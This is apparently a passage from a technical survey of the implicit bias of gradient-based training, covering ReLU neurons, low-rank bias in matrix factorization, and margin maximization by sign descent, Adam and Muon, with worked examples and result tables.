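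Two small datasets show the source of the difficulty. In the first, the input $(2,0,0)$ has target 2 and the input $(0,1,0)$ has target 1. We set the slope of the ReLU at zero to 1 so that training can leave the origin. Gradient flow ends at $(1,1,0)$. Since neither input involves the third weight, $(1,1,-c)$ fits the data exactly for every $c$, so $R(1,1,0)\le R(1,1,-c)$.

The second dataset adds the input $(1,-2,1)$ with target 0. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on this input whenever $w_1-2w_2+w_3\le0$, so $(1,1,0)$ is still an exact fit. But $w_1$ grows faster than $w_2$ early in training, so $w_1-2w_2+w_3$ is positive for a while and the new example pushes $w_3$ below zero. Then $w_2$ catches up, the neuron switches off on that example, and nothing pulls $w_3$ back. The run ends at $(1,1,-c)$ with $c$ about 0.03, which requires $R(1,1,-c)\le R(1,1,0)$. The two inequalities together imply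 $R(1,1,-c)=R(1,1,0)$, although gradient flow reaches one of these points on the first dataset and the other on the second. The general proof has to show that conflicts of this kind leave no useful ranking.

The theorem rules out an exact description of the endpoint that uses only the final weights and holds for every dataset. A function that also depends on the data may still describe it. The endpoint is also predictable, since gradient flow is deterministic and solving the differential equation gives the endpoint here. The result depends on the flat half of the ReLU. A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, so each target fixes $\langle w,x_n\rangle$ exactly, and gradient flow from zero again finds the exact fit with the smallest norm.

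Vardi and Shamir also show that an approximate description holds even for the ordinary ReLU. Let $w_*$ be any exact fit. Each example on which the neuron is active moves $w$ in a direction that does not increase its distance from $w_*$, and inactive examples do not move it. A run that starts at zero therefore ends at some $w$ with $\|w-w_*\|\le\|w_*\|$, and hence $\|w\|\le2\|w_*\|$. Since this holds for every exact fit, the endpoint is at most twice as long as the shortest exact fit. This bound excludes very long solutions but still allows a wide range of predictions on new inputs.

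For networks with one hidden layer, Vardi and Shamir prove a similar impossibility result with one exception, a property called balancedness. Under gradient flow, the squared length of a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weight vector minus the square of its outgoing weight stays constant. If the weights start very small, the two squares therefore stay nearly equal. This constrains the relative size of the weights in the two layers, but rescaling a ReLU neuron can change that relative size without changing the function the network computes.

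## Low-rank bias in matrix factorization

A network of several linear layers computes a linear function, but its training is nonlinear because the layers' weight matrices are multiplied together. Researchers often study such networks on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. For example, a film service might use the ratings its users have given to predict how they would rate other films.

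Let $b_{ij}$ be the known entries and $\Omega$ the set of their positions. The model is a product of $N$ matrices, $W=W_NW_{N-1}\cdots W_1$, and the loss is

$$\ell(W)=\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(W_{ij}-b_{ij})^2 .$$

The inner dimensions of the factors are large enough for their product $W$ to equal any matrix of the right size. Each known entry is a training example, and each missing entry is a new input. A theorem about $W$ is therefore a theorem about predictions, unlike a theorem about the parameter norm of a ReLU network.

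### Rank and nuclear norm

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition $\sum_r\sigma_ru_rv_r^\top$ with singular values $\sigma_r\ge0$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a rank-one table of film ratings, every rating is a number for the user times a number for the film. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is also the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries listed as a vector.

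A missing entry is predictable only if the table has some structure, and low rank is the usual assumption. Finding the completion of lowest rank is computationally hard in the worst case. The nuclear norm is convex and much easier to minimize, and if the true matrix has low rank, meets some technical conditions and has enough known entries, minimizing the nuclear norm recovers it exactly. With fewer known entries the two criteria can disagree, as in

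$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank one only when $x=4$, which makes the second row twice the first. The singular values are then 5 and 0, so the nuclear norm is 5. The nuclear norm reaches its minimum of 4 at $x=1$, where the singular values are 3 and 1. The Frobenius norm is smallest at $x=0$. All three completions fit the known entries exactly.

If gradient descent is applied directly to the four entries, starting from zero, it leaves $x$ at 0 because the loss does not depend on $x$. In a factorized model, the parameters that produce $x$ also produce the known entries, so fitting those entries changes $x$.

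### The nuclear-norm conjecture

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) studied positive semidefinite matrices written as $X=UU^\top$, where $U$ is square. One experiment used 300 random linear measurements of a hidden $50\times50$ matrix of rank two. Gradient descent on $U$, started near zero with small steps, reconstructed the hidden matrix well, although infinitely many others fit the measurements. The nuclear norm of its solution was almost the smallest possible among the matrices that fit them.

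They conjectured that this holds in general when gradient flow starts from any full-rank matrix multiplied by a small number $\alpha$ and runs until it converges. If the endpoints approach a limit as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, and that limit fits the data, they conjectured that it has the smallest nuclear norm of all exact fits.

They proved this for the case where training starts at a multiple of the identity and the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors, so the problem reduces to one nonnegative number per eigenvector, each the square of a parameter. The two-weight regression with $w_i=u_i^2$ had the same structure, and there gradient flow from a tiny start approached $(0,5/2)$, the nonnegative exact fit with the smallest sum. For a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries, the sum of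 the entries is the nuclear norm.

The measurements in matrix completion generally do not commute, and there the support came from experiments. Gunasekar and colleagues searched through $3\times3$ problems with four known entries, trying ten values for each entry in all fifteen possible patterns. From starts of norm 0.001 or less, most runs ended close to the smallest nuclear norm, but from a start of norm 1 the tendency weakened. They also used about 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset:

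| Method | Test error | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 0.288 | 8,391 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 0.263 | 8,876 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix entries | 1.000 | 20,912 |

Factorization changed the predictions substantially, but the factorized run ended with a nuclear norm 6% above the minimum and a lower test error than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. Gunasekar and colleagues could only approximate gradient flow coarsely on this dataset. They also saw gaps in some smaller problems, and said these might be due to numerical error or an initialization that was not small enough, or might mean that the conjecture needed to be weakened.

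### Deeper factorizations

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied matrix completion with few known entries, where the solution with the smallest nuclear norm may not have the lowest rank. They completed random $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 using products of two, three and four matrices. When many entries were known, nuclear-norm minimization and factorizations of every depth recovered the true matrix. When few were known, depths 3 and 4 gave much smaller errors than depth 2. Compared with the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, all the factorizations ended with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank, a continuous measure that ignores very small singular values.

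They also extended the proof for commuting measurements to any depth. By this theorem, products of two matrices and products of four both reach the smallest nuclear norm, but in the experiments depth clearly changed the solution. The commuting case, which had been the main theoretical support for the conjecture, is therefore a poor guide to matrix completion.

Their alternative was to follow the singular values of $W$ during training. Let $g_r=-\langle\nabla\ell(W),u_rv_r^\top\rangle$ be the rate at which the loss falls as $\sigma_r$ increases. Under gradient flow,

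$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,g_r .$$

This requires a balanced start, $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top$ for neighboring layers, which holds approximately when all the weights start near zero. The formula is easy to derive when each layer is a single positive number. If $N$ equal layers multiply to $\sigma$, each equals $\sigma^{1/N}$. The gradient for one layer is $g$ times the product of the other $N-1$ layers, and a change in that layer affects $\sigma$ through the same product. Each layer therefore contributes $\sigma^{2(N-1)/N}g$ to the growth of $\sigma$, for a total of $N\sigma^{2(N-1)/N}g$.

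With one layer ($N=1$), the size of a singular value does not affect how fast it changes. With two layers, a singular value of 1 changes 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 under the same pull $g$, and with three layers about 460 times as fast.

### Learning by strength

Suppose every entry of a symmetric target is known, the target has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and a two-layer factorization starts at a small multiple of the identity. Each direction then develops independently. If $\theta$ is the learned strength in a direction and $\lambda$ the target strength, then, after a rescaling of time that removes a factor of 2,

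$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(\lambda-\theta),\qquad \theta(t)=\frac{\lambda}{1+(\lambda/\theta_0-1)e^{-\lambda t}} .$$

Growth is exponential at rate $\lambda$ while $\theta$ is small, and it levels off as $\theta$ approaches $\lambda$. The direction is half learned at $t=\frac1\lambda\log(\lambda/\theta_0-1)$. From $\theta_0=0.001$ this is 2.07 for the stronger direction and 6.91 for the weaker one:

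| Time | Learned strength, target 4 | Learned strength, target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2.07 | 2.00 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 6.91 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

Around $t=4$ the matrix is almost exactly rank one, and it approaches rank two only later. A smaller initialization separates these stages more sharply. Starting from one millionth, the two components are half learned at $t=3.80$ and $t=13.82$.

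This order requires the factorization. Without it, the equation is $d\theta/dt=\lambda-\theta$, and starting near zero, both directions reach half their final values at about $t=0.69$. The order also depends on the optimizer, since Muon gives all singular directions of its update equal strength and learns them together.

When every entry is known, training ends at the target regardless of the order in which directions grow. The order affects the endpoint when entries are missing, because training may reach a low-rank matrix that already fits all the known entries. The gradient then vanishes before the weaker directions have grown, so they stay near zero.

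Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that gradient descent with finite steps also learns stronger directions first. Their proof covers fully known symmetric targets and layers that start at a multiple of the identity. In a two-layer example with a $200\times200$ target whose nonzero eigenvalues were 10, 5 and 1, their theorem allows learning rates up to 0.025, and they used 0.01. The effective rank, measured as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, fell from 200 to about 1. It then rose in steps to about 1.5 and 1.6, the values for the target's two and three strongest directions. The plateaus came at the times they had calculated from their theory and the target's eigenvalues, which are unknown in a real completion problem.

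The same analysis shows that if every layer starts at exactly the same positive multiple of the identity, training cannot learn a negative eigenvalue, because the product of the layers would have to pass through zero in that direction. The product converges to zero there instead. If one layer starts at a slightly smaller multiple, gradient descent recovers all the eigenvalues.

### Norms against rank

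Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a problem in which lowering the rank and keeping any norm small are incompatible. Up to the order of rows and columns, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every exact fit has determinant $0\cdot x-1\cdot1=-1$, so its rank is two. But as $x$ grows, one singular value goes to infinity and the other to zero. Razin and Cohen measured effective rank by dividing the singular values by their sum and taking the exponential of the entropy of the result. This measure falls from 2 at $x=0$ to about 1.001 at $x=100$, while every norm goes to infinity with $x$.

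Suppose the product matrix starts with a positive determinant. In a factorization with at least two layers, a small singular value changes at a rate at most proportional to its size, so it cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant therefore stays positive. Every exact fit has determinant $-1$, so the run cannot converge to one, and the loss can approach zero only if $x$ goes to infinity. For example, if the top left entry is off by 0.01 and the two ones are exact, a positive determinant requires $x>100$.

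For many common random initializations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the weights are. The theorem shows that under gradient flow from a balanced start, all norms grow without limit if the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two layers starting at a multiple of the identity. For greater depths and random starts, they showed this only in experiments.

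The effect does not require the known diagonal entry to be exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01, the completion with $x=100$ has rank one, whereas the completion with $x=0.01$ has the smallest nuclear norm. When the starting determinant is positive and the loss goes to zero, the theorem still implies that $x$ ends at 100 or more.

Razin and Cohen concluded that minimization of rank may describe the bias better than minimization of a norm. Their diverging example does not strictly refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, though, because the conjecture applies only if the endpoints have a limit. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, supplied a counterexample that meets the conjecture's conditions. It is a symmetric $4\times4$ matrix whose upper right block is

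$$\begin{pmatrix}1&R\\R&x\end{pmatrix},$$

with the same block at the lower left and all other entries unknown. For $R=100$, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has $x=1$ and a norm of 400. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start instead reaches a rank-one completion with $x=10{,}000$ and a norm of 20,002. The proof holds for every $R>1$. With $R=2$ the block is the small table from the beginning of this section, so gradient flow on a two-layer factorization of that table predicts 4 and not 1.

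Li and colleagues describe the path of training by a procedure called greedy low-rank learning. It starts at the zero matrix and adds a tiny amount of $uu^\top$, the direction in which the loss falls fastest, where $u$ is the top eigenvector of the negative gradient. It then runs gradient descent among rank-one matrices until it reaches a stationary point. If that point does not minimize the loss over all allowed matrices, the procedure adds the direction that now lowers the loss fastest and continues among matrices of rank two, and so on. Each phase also adjusts the directions found earlier.

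Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow on a two-layer factorization follows the first phase of this greedy procedure as the initialization shrinks to zero. The proof requires the top eigenvalue of the negative gradient at zero to be positive and larger than the second, and the initial matrix to have a component along the top eigenvector. If the first phase ends at an exact fit, gradient flow ends there too. For later phases, the proof also assumes that gradient flow keeps a component along the next direction as it approaches each stationary point. Li and colleagues expect this to hold except in special cases, but did not prove it. When they trained on $20\times20$ matrices of rank three with 30% of the entries known, the path of gradient descent moved closer to the greedy path as they shrank the initialization.

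A greedy procedure may not find the lowest possible rank. Finding it is hard in the worst case, so we shouldn't expect gradient descent to always succeed either. We can still use the greedy account to predict how gradient descent will fill in the missing entries, by running the greedy procedure on the known ones. As with the single ReLU neuron, making the prediction requires following a path, but this path is simple to describe.

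### The size of the initial weights

The results on greedy learning hold in the limit as the initialization shrinks to zero, and the bias is weaker at practical sizes. Li and colleagues estimated how much of the second direction is present when a two-layer factorization has learned the first. If the two directions initially grow at rates $\mu_1>\mu_2$ and the product matrix starts at size $\alpha$, this amount is roughly $\alpha^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$. For $\alpha=0.0001$, it is 0.01 when the second rate is half the first, but 0.4 when the second rate is nine tenths of the first. For three or more layers initialized at a multiple of the identity, they proved under further conditions that the amount is at most proportional to $\alpha$. This fits the experiments of Arora and colleagues, in which halving the initial weights changed the results at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depth 3.

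Large initial weights can produce a different bias. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyzed this transition in a family of simple linear networks in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. At large scales, the network is in the kernel or "lazy" regime, where it behaves like a linear model in fixed features and gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest norm for those features. At small scales, it is in the "rich" regime, where gradient descent can have another kind of bias, such as a preference for few nonzero weights.

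The regression with one equation, $w_1+2w_2=5$, shows the whole range. Write each weight as a difference of squares, $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, and start all four parameters at $\sqrt\alpha$, so that both weights are zero for every $\alpha$. Gradient flow then ends at

$$w_1=2\alpha\sinh p,\qquad w_2=2\alpha\sinh 2p,$$

where $p$ is the number that makes the fit exact.

| $\alpha$ | Endpoint $(w_1,w_2)$ | Prediction at $(2,-1)$ |
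|---|---|---|
| 100 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 |
| 0.01 | (0.16, 2.42) | −2.11 |
| 0.000001 | (0.002, 2.50) | −2.50 |

With $\alpha=100$, no parameter has to change by more than about half a percent. Since $\sinh p$ is close to $p$ for small $p$, the second weight is twice the first, and the endpoint is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the parameters have to grow exponentially by a large factor, and the second weight becomes much larger than the first. Every row uses the same data, model and optimizer, so a forecast that omitted the scale of the initial weights could be wrong by 2.5.

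The same mechanism applies to singular values. When they start small and must grow by a large factor, differences in their growth rates spread them apart, which favors low-rank solutions. This preference fades if they all start large and barely change, because their speeds then stay nearly equal.

The learning rate has a less clear effect. In linear regression, it does not change the endpoint of a run that converges. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that in a factorized model with commuting measurements, gradient flow stays on a curved surface, but finite steps and momentum can leave it. The endpoint can therefore depend on the learning rate in principle. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) reports no clear effect from varying the learning rate on a $100\times100$ matrix of rank three with 900 sampled entries. Starting closer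 to zero made the singular values fall off faster. But even after a million steps, ordinary factorization produced a matrix of only approximately low rank, with small singular values beyond the third.

### Nonlinear networks

It is not obvious what should have low rank in a nonlinear network. In a linear network, the product of the weight matrices is the function the network computes, but a ReLU network has no such matrix. Low rank in each layer's weights would still leave much of the function undetermined.

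Razin and Cohen tested convolutional arithmetic circuits, a kind of nonlinear network for which the question has a clear meaning because a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions, completely represents the function the network computes. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that add up to it, where each term is a product of one vector per dimension. In their experiments, gradient descent on the tensor's factorization tended to find tensors of low rank. They did not prove this, and they hypothesized that it extends to other networks. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) restates the matrix result with the same caution, as "a potentially more useful interpretation" than norms.

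Li and colleagues left open whether ordinary deep networks have a counterpart to greedy low-rank learning. Woodworth and colleagues observed the transition between the kernel and rich regimes in multilayer nonlinear networks, but their complete analysis covers only the linear family.

Hou and colleagues strengthened the bias toward low rank by changing the model. They wrote the matrix as $UDV^\top$, kept the norms of $U$ and $V$ below a fixed bound, and used a diagonal matrix $D$ to set the scale. In their noiseless completion experiments, this model reached a rank of exactly three for every initialization and learning rate they tried. They then built neural networks with bounded layers and diagonal layers between them. These networks performed about as well as standard ones on several regression and classification tasks, and their weights had low enough rank to allow substantial pruning.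 The evidence is experimental and concerns the altered architecture, so it does not establish that gradient descent produces low-rank weights in standard networks.

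## Proofs about Adam, sign descent and Muon

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of Euclidean length, and on separable data it maximizes a margin measured the same way. Measuring step length differently leads to a different update rule and a different margin. Sign descent and spectral descent fit this pattern exactly, but Adam fits it only in part, and the results proved for it differ with the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the small stability constant in its denominator.

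### A norm for each update

A norm $\|\cdot\|$ assigns a size to every possible step. Given the gradient $g$, steepest descent takes the step of size one that lowers the loss fastest to first order,

$$u=\arg\min_{\|u\|=1}\langle u,g\rangle ,$$

and multiplies it by the learning rate. (Some versions also scale the step by the size of the gradient, which doesn't change its direction.) Along $u$ the loss falls at a rate equal to the dual norm $\|g\|_*$, the largest inner product that $g$ has with any vector of size one.

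Suppose the gradient is $(-3,-1)$. In the Euclidean norm, the best step of size one points along $(3,1)$, and the loss falls at a rate of 3.16. The maximum-coordinate norm, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest absolute entry, so a step of size one can move both coordinates by 1. The best step is then $(1,1)$, which is sign descent, and the rate is 4. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and the best step moves only the steepest coordinate. That step is $(1,0)$, which is coordinate descent, and the rate is 3.

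The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, and steepest descent in this norm is called spectral descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) show that running spectral descent on all layers at once is steepest descent in a single norm, the largest of the layers' spectral norms.

### A margin for each norm

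With the squared loss, steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the exact fit that is smallest in that norm. Classification is simpler. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that for separable data and the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm satisfies

$$\min_n\frac{\langle w(t),x_n\rangle}{\|w(t)\|}\;\longrightarrow\;\max_{\|w\|\le1}\min_n\langle w,x_n\rangle ,$$

where each $x_n$ has already absorbed its label. This holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

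The proof is short in continuous time, with the weights moving at speed one. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible margin and $w_*$ a vector of norm one that achieves it. The negative gradient is $\sum_ne^{-\langle w,x_n\rangle}x_n$. Its inner product with $w_*$ is at least $\gamma\mathcal L$, because every example has a score of at least $\gamma$ under $w_*$. Hence $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*\ge\gamma\mathcal L$, and $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ grows at a rate of at least $\gamma$, while $\|w\|$ grows at a rate of at most 1. The smallest score is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so after time $t$ the margin is at least $(\gamma t+a)/(t+b)$, where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend only on the starting point. This bound tends to $\gamma$ as $t$ grows.

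The limit on step size matters for coordinate descent on the exponential loss, which is another form of AdaBoost, an older method that combines many weak classifiers. Gunasekar and colleagues note that if every step minimizes the loss along its coordinate, the steps can become infinitely long and the weights can converge to a direction that does not maximize the $\ell_1$ margin.

The norms can give different solutions even with a single training example, such as $(2,1)$ with a positive label. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along $(2,1)$, while sign descent moves along $(1,1)$.

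| Direction | Euclidean margin | Maximum-coordinate margin | Score at (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | −0.5 |

Each direction has the largest possible margin in its own norm, and they give the new input $(1,-1.5)$ opposite labels.

Spectral descent needs a matrix to show its effect, since the spectral norm of a single row is just its Euclidean length. Consider a linear classifier that scores a $2\times2$ input $X$ by adding up the products of its entries with those of a weight matrix $W$. The only training example, again positive, is

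$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent moves along $X$ itself and sign descent along the matrix of all ones. Spectral descent sets both singular values of $X$, which are 3 and 1, to one, so it moves along the identity matrix. On a new input with top row $(-1,3)$ and bottom row $(0,0)$, these matrices give scores of 1 for gradient descent, 2 for sign descent and −1 for spectral descent.

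Gronich and Vardi report that Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved the corresponding margin results for spectral descent and Muon on multiclass linear models. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extended the theory of steepest descent to homogeneous networks. As with gradient descent, the guarantee for these networks covers only KKT points of the margin problem, which is defined in the relevant norm.

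### Adam's stability constant

On separable data the gradient shrinks toward zero, so the root of Adam's averaged squared gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$, eventually falls far below the stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$. The update is then close to $\eta\hat m/\epsilon$, where $\eta$ is Adam's learning rate and $\hat m$ is the averaged gradient. This is gradient descent with momentum and the much larger learning rate $\eta/\epsilon$.

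The earliest theorems concern this final phase. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) found a bias toward the Euclidean margin on homogeneous networks. Gronich and Vardi explain that this result covers Adam without momentum in the numerator and relies on $\epsilon$ eventually dominating the denominator.

The limit can be irrelevant to any feasible run. In the example with input $(2,1)$, Adam moves along $(1,1)$ while the gradient is much larger than $\epsilon$. The gradient reaches $10^{-8}$ when the score is about 18.4 and both weights are about 6.1. If Adam switched abruptly to gradient descent at that point, the classifier would have to reach a score of about 49 before it labeled $(1,-1.5)$ as positive, which would take roughly $4\times10^{15}$ further steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

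*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) therefore sets $\epsilon=0$. It proves that Adam maximizes the maximum-coordinate margin for linear classifiers when gradients are computed on all the data. The proof requires $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, as in the default settings, and an initial gradient with no zero entries. The learning rate must decrease to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite, and its schedule must also meet a mild technical condition.

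This happens because a small learning rate leaves the weights almost unchanged over the period the running averages cover. The numerator of Adam's update is then close to the current gradient and the denominator is close to its absolute value, so their ratio is close to $+1$ or $-1$. This approximation fails for a coordinate whose gradient is passing near zero. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, a bound used in the proof allows one step to move a coordinate by as much as 7.3 times the learning rate. But the proof shows that such large steps cannot persist, and that over a long run the largest weight grows no faster than the sum of the learning rates, up to a constant, as in sign descent.

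Adam can also converge much faster than gradient descent, whose error in the margin shrinks about like $1/\log t$. If Adam's learning rate falls like $t^{-a}$ with $a<2/3$, the bound on the error shrinks like $t^{-a/2}$. For $a=1/2$, a run ten thousand times as long cuts the bound by a factor of ten. For $a=1$, the bound shrinks only like $1/\log t$.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues generated ten datasets of 50 random points in 50 dimensions and chose the one where the two margins differed most. Over a million steps, Adam approached the largest maximum-coordinate margin with both $\epsilon=0$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, while gradient descent approached the largest Euclidean margin. Leaving out the stability constant $\epsilon$ therefore seems to be the better approximation for linear classifiers at practical training lengths.

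AdamW also explicitly pulls the weights toward zero. Xie and Li (2024), whose result Zhang and colleagues describe, also omitted $\epsilon$. They proved that if AdamW converges, it ends at a KKT point of minimizing the loss subject to a bound on the maximum-coordinate norm. A simple calculation shows why the limit applies to each coordinate. If Adam's ratio stays at 1 for some coordinate, AdamW moves it by $\eta-\eta\lambda\theta$ per step, which is zero at $\theta=1/\lambda$. On the training example $(2,1)$ with $\lambda=0.1$, both weights approach 10. The direction is again $(1,1)$, but the weights stay finite and the loss does not reach zero.

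### Training on one example at a time

Gradient descent on separable data keeps its Euclidean bias when it uses random batches, but Baek, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that Adam's bias can change.

Suppose two training examples have gradients $(-1,-1)$ and $(-0.8,0.8)$, which sum to $(-1.8,-0.2)$. With both examples in one batch, Adam divides each entry of the sum by about its absolute value and moves along $(1,1)$. With one example per batch, $\hat v$ averages the squares of the separate gradients. These squares sum to 1.64 in both coordinates, so Adam divides both coordinates of each gradient by the same number. Over a full pass through the data, it moves along $(1.8,0.2)$, as gradient descent would.

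This cancellation is exact because the two features in each example have the same absolute value. For data of this kind, Baek and colleagues proved that Adam with $\epsilon=0$, cycling through the examples in a fixed order, converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the learning rate falls like $t^{-a}$ with $2/3<a\le1$. In an experiment with four such examples in four dimensions, Adam went to the Euclidean solution when each step used one example and to the maximum-coordinate solution when each step used all four.

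For other datasets, they analyzed a simplified algorithm that approximates Adam when $\beta_2$ is close to 1. If its weights and updates converge in direction, and the support vectors are linearly independent, the limit solves

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\sum_k m_kw_k^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad m_k=\sqrt{\sum_ic_i^2x_{ik}^2}.$$

The number $c_i$ is the share of example $i$ in the solution. This definition is circular because the shares also define the problem being solved. Baek and colleagues looked for consistent values by guessing the shares, solving the problem, replacing the guess with the resulting shares and repeating. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, the direction they computed matched the one Adam reached with a batch size of one and differed from both standard maximum-margin solutions. The procedure comes close to predicting Adam's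 direction from the training data alone. However, they have not proved that it always converges, and a dataset could have several consistent solutions.

Adam can also still reach the maximum-coordinate solution. One dataset in the experiments contains the example $(1,0.1,0.1,0.1)$ and three others with much larger scores. If that example is the only support vector, each $m_k$ is proportional to its $k$-th feature. Dividing each feature by its $m_k$ then gives the direction $(1,1,1,1)$, which Adam approached in the experiments.

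Sign descent with momentum, known as Signum, behaves more consistently because it averages gradients over many batches before taking the sign, so the average resembles the full gradient. Baek and colleagues proved that, for any batch size, Signum comes as close as desired to the largest maximum-coordinate margin if the momentum $\beta$ is close enough to 1. With 100 batches per pass through the data, their sufficient condition requires $\beta$ above 0.9999, but 0.99 was enough in their experiment with ten examples.

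### Muon and Adam on smooth networks

Gronich and Vardi extended the full-batch results to homogeneous networks whose output is continuously differentiable in the parameters. This class includes deep linear networks and squared-ReLU networks, but not ordinary ReLU networks. In continuous time, Adam with $\epsilon=0$ approaches a KKT point of the margin problem for the maximum-coordinate norm, and Muon with exact computation approaches a KKT point of the margin problem for the largest spectral norm of any layer.

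For a network of degree $L$, the proofs require the learning rate to fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, but slowly enough that its integral diverges. They also assume that the parameters converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin. Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence in direction for gradient descent under suitable conditions, but no such proof exists for Adam or Muon.

In practice, many users of Muon apply it to the weight matrices and Adam to the remaining parameters. The relevant norm is then

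$$\|\theta\|=\max\left\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\max_k\|W_k\|_{\mathrm{sp}},\ \|u\|_\infty\right\},$$

where $u$ holds the parameters trained with Adam, $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm, and $\eta_A$ and $\eta_M$ are the base learning rates of Adam and Muon. If Muon's rate is ten times Adam's, a spectral norm of 10 counts as much as a single Adam-trained parameter of size 1. The ratio of two learning rates therefore affects which classifier the theorem points to, even in the limit of long training.

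The experiments used networks with one hidden layer that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. The learning rate fell as $t^{-0.8}$, and training continued until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalized gradient descent ended with the largest Euclidean margin, Signum and Adam with the largest maximum-coordinate margins, and Muon with the largest spectral margin. Signum had a larger maximum-coordinate margin than Adam, as one would expect if Adam only approximates sign descent. The ranking also held for ordinary ReLU networks. The theorem extends to those networks only if certain normalized gradients converge, and in these runs they appeared not to.

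### Three regimes for the learning rate

The fast decay in these theorems is uncommon in practice. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, examined what happens without it. They again used full-batch Adam in continuous time with $\epsilon=0$, but allowed any homogeneous network, including ReLU networks without bias terms. The schedule is $\eta(t)=\eta_0(1+t)^\alpha$ with $\alpha>-1$, and the results assume that the loss goes to zero while the normalized margin stays above some positive number. Adam's behavior then depends on where $\alpha$ lies:

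- **Slow**, $\alpha<\frac1L-1$. If the network is smooth and its parameters converge in direction, the limit is a KKT point of the maximum-coordinate margin problem. This is essentially the earlier theorem.
- **Intermediate**, $\frac1L-1\le\alpha\le\frac1L-\frac12$. The same conclusion holds if the gradient converges in direction and every parameter keeps a nonzero share of it. Whether it holds without this condition is unknown.
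- **Fast**, $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$. Adam maximizes, in the KKT sense, a weighted Euclidean margin whose weights differ from run to run.

For a three-layer network, the boundaries are $\frac13-1\approx-0.67$ and $\frac13-\frac12\approx-0.17$. A constant learning rate ($\alpha=0$) is in the fast regime, and an inverse-square-root schedule ($\alpha=-0.5$) is in the intermediate regime.

| Degree $L$ | Lower boundary | Upper boundary | Constant | Inverse square root |
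|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Intermediate | Slow |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.17 | Fast | Intermediate |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Fast | Intermediate |

A constant learning rate is in the fast regime for networks with three or more layers, but a learning rate that decays as the inverse square root never is, because the upper boundary always stays above $-0.5$. The theorem for linear classifiers with a decaying learning rate is therefore a poor guide to deep networks trained with a constant one.

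The condition in the intermediate regime is also restrictive. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on every training example, the gradient with respect to its parameters is exactly zero, and the theorem does not apply.

### Where the boundaries come from

Adam's average of squared gradients keeps at least a fraction $\beta_2$ of its value at each step, because $v_t\ge\beta_2v_{t-1}$. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the denominator $\sqrt v$ can fall by at most about 0.05% per step. Adam resembles sign descent as long as the gradient shrinks much more slowly than this.

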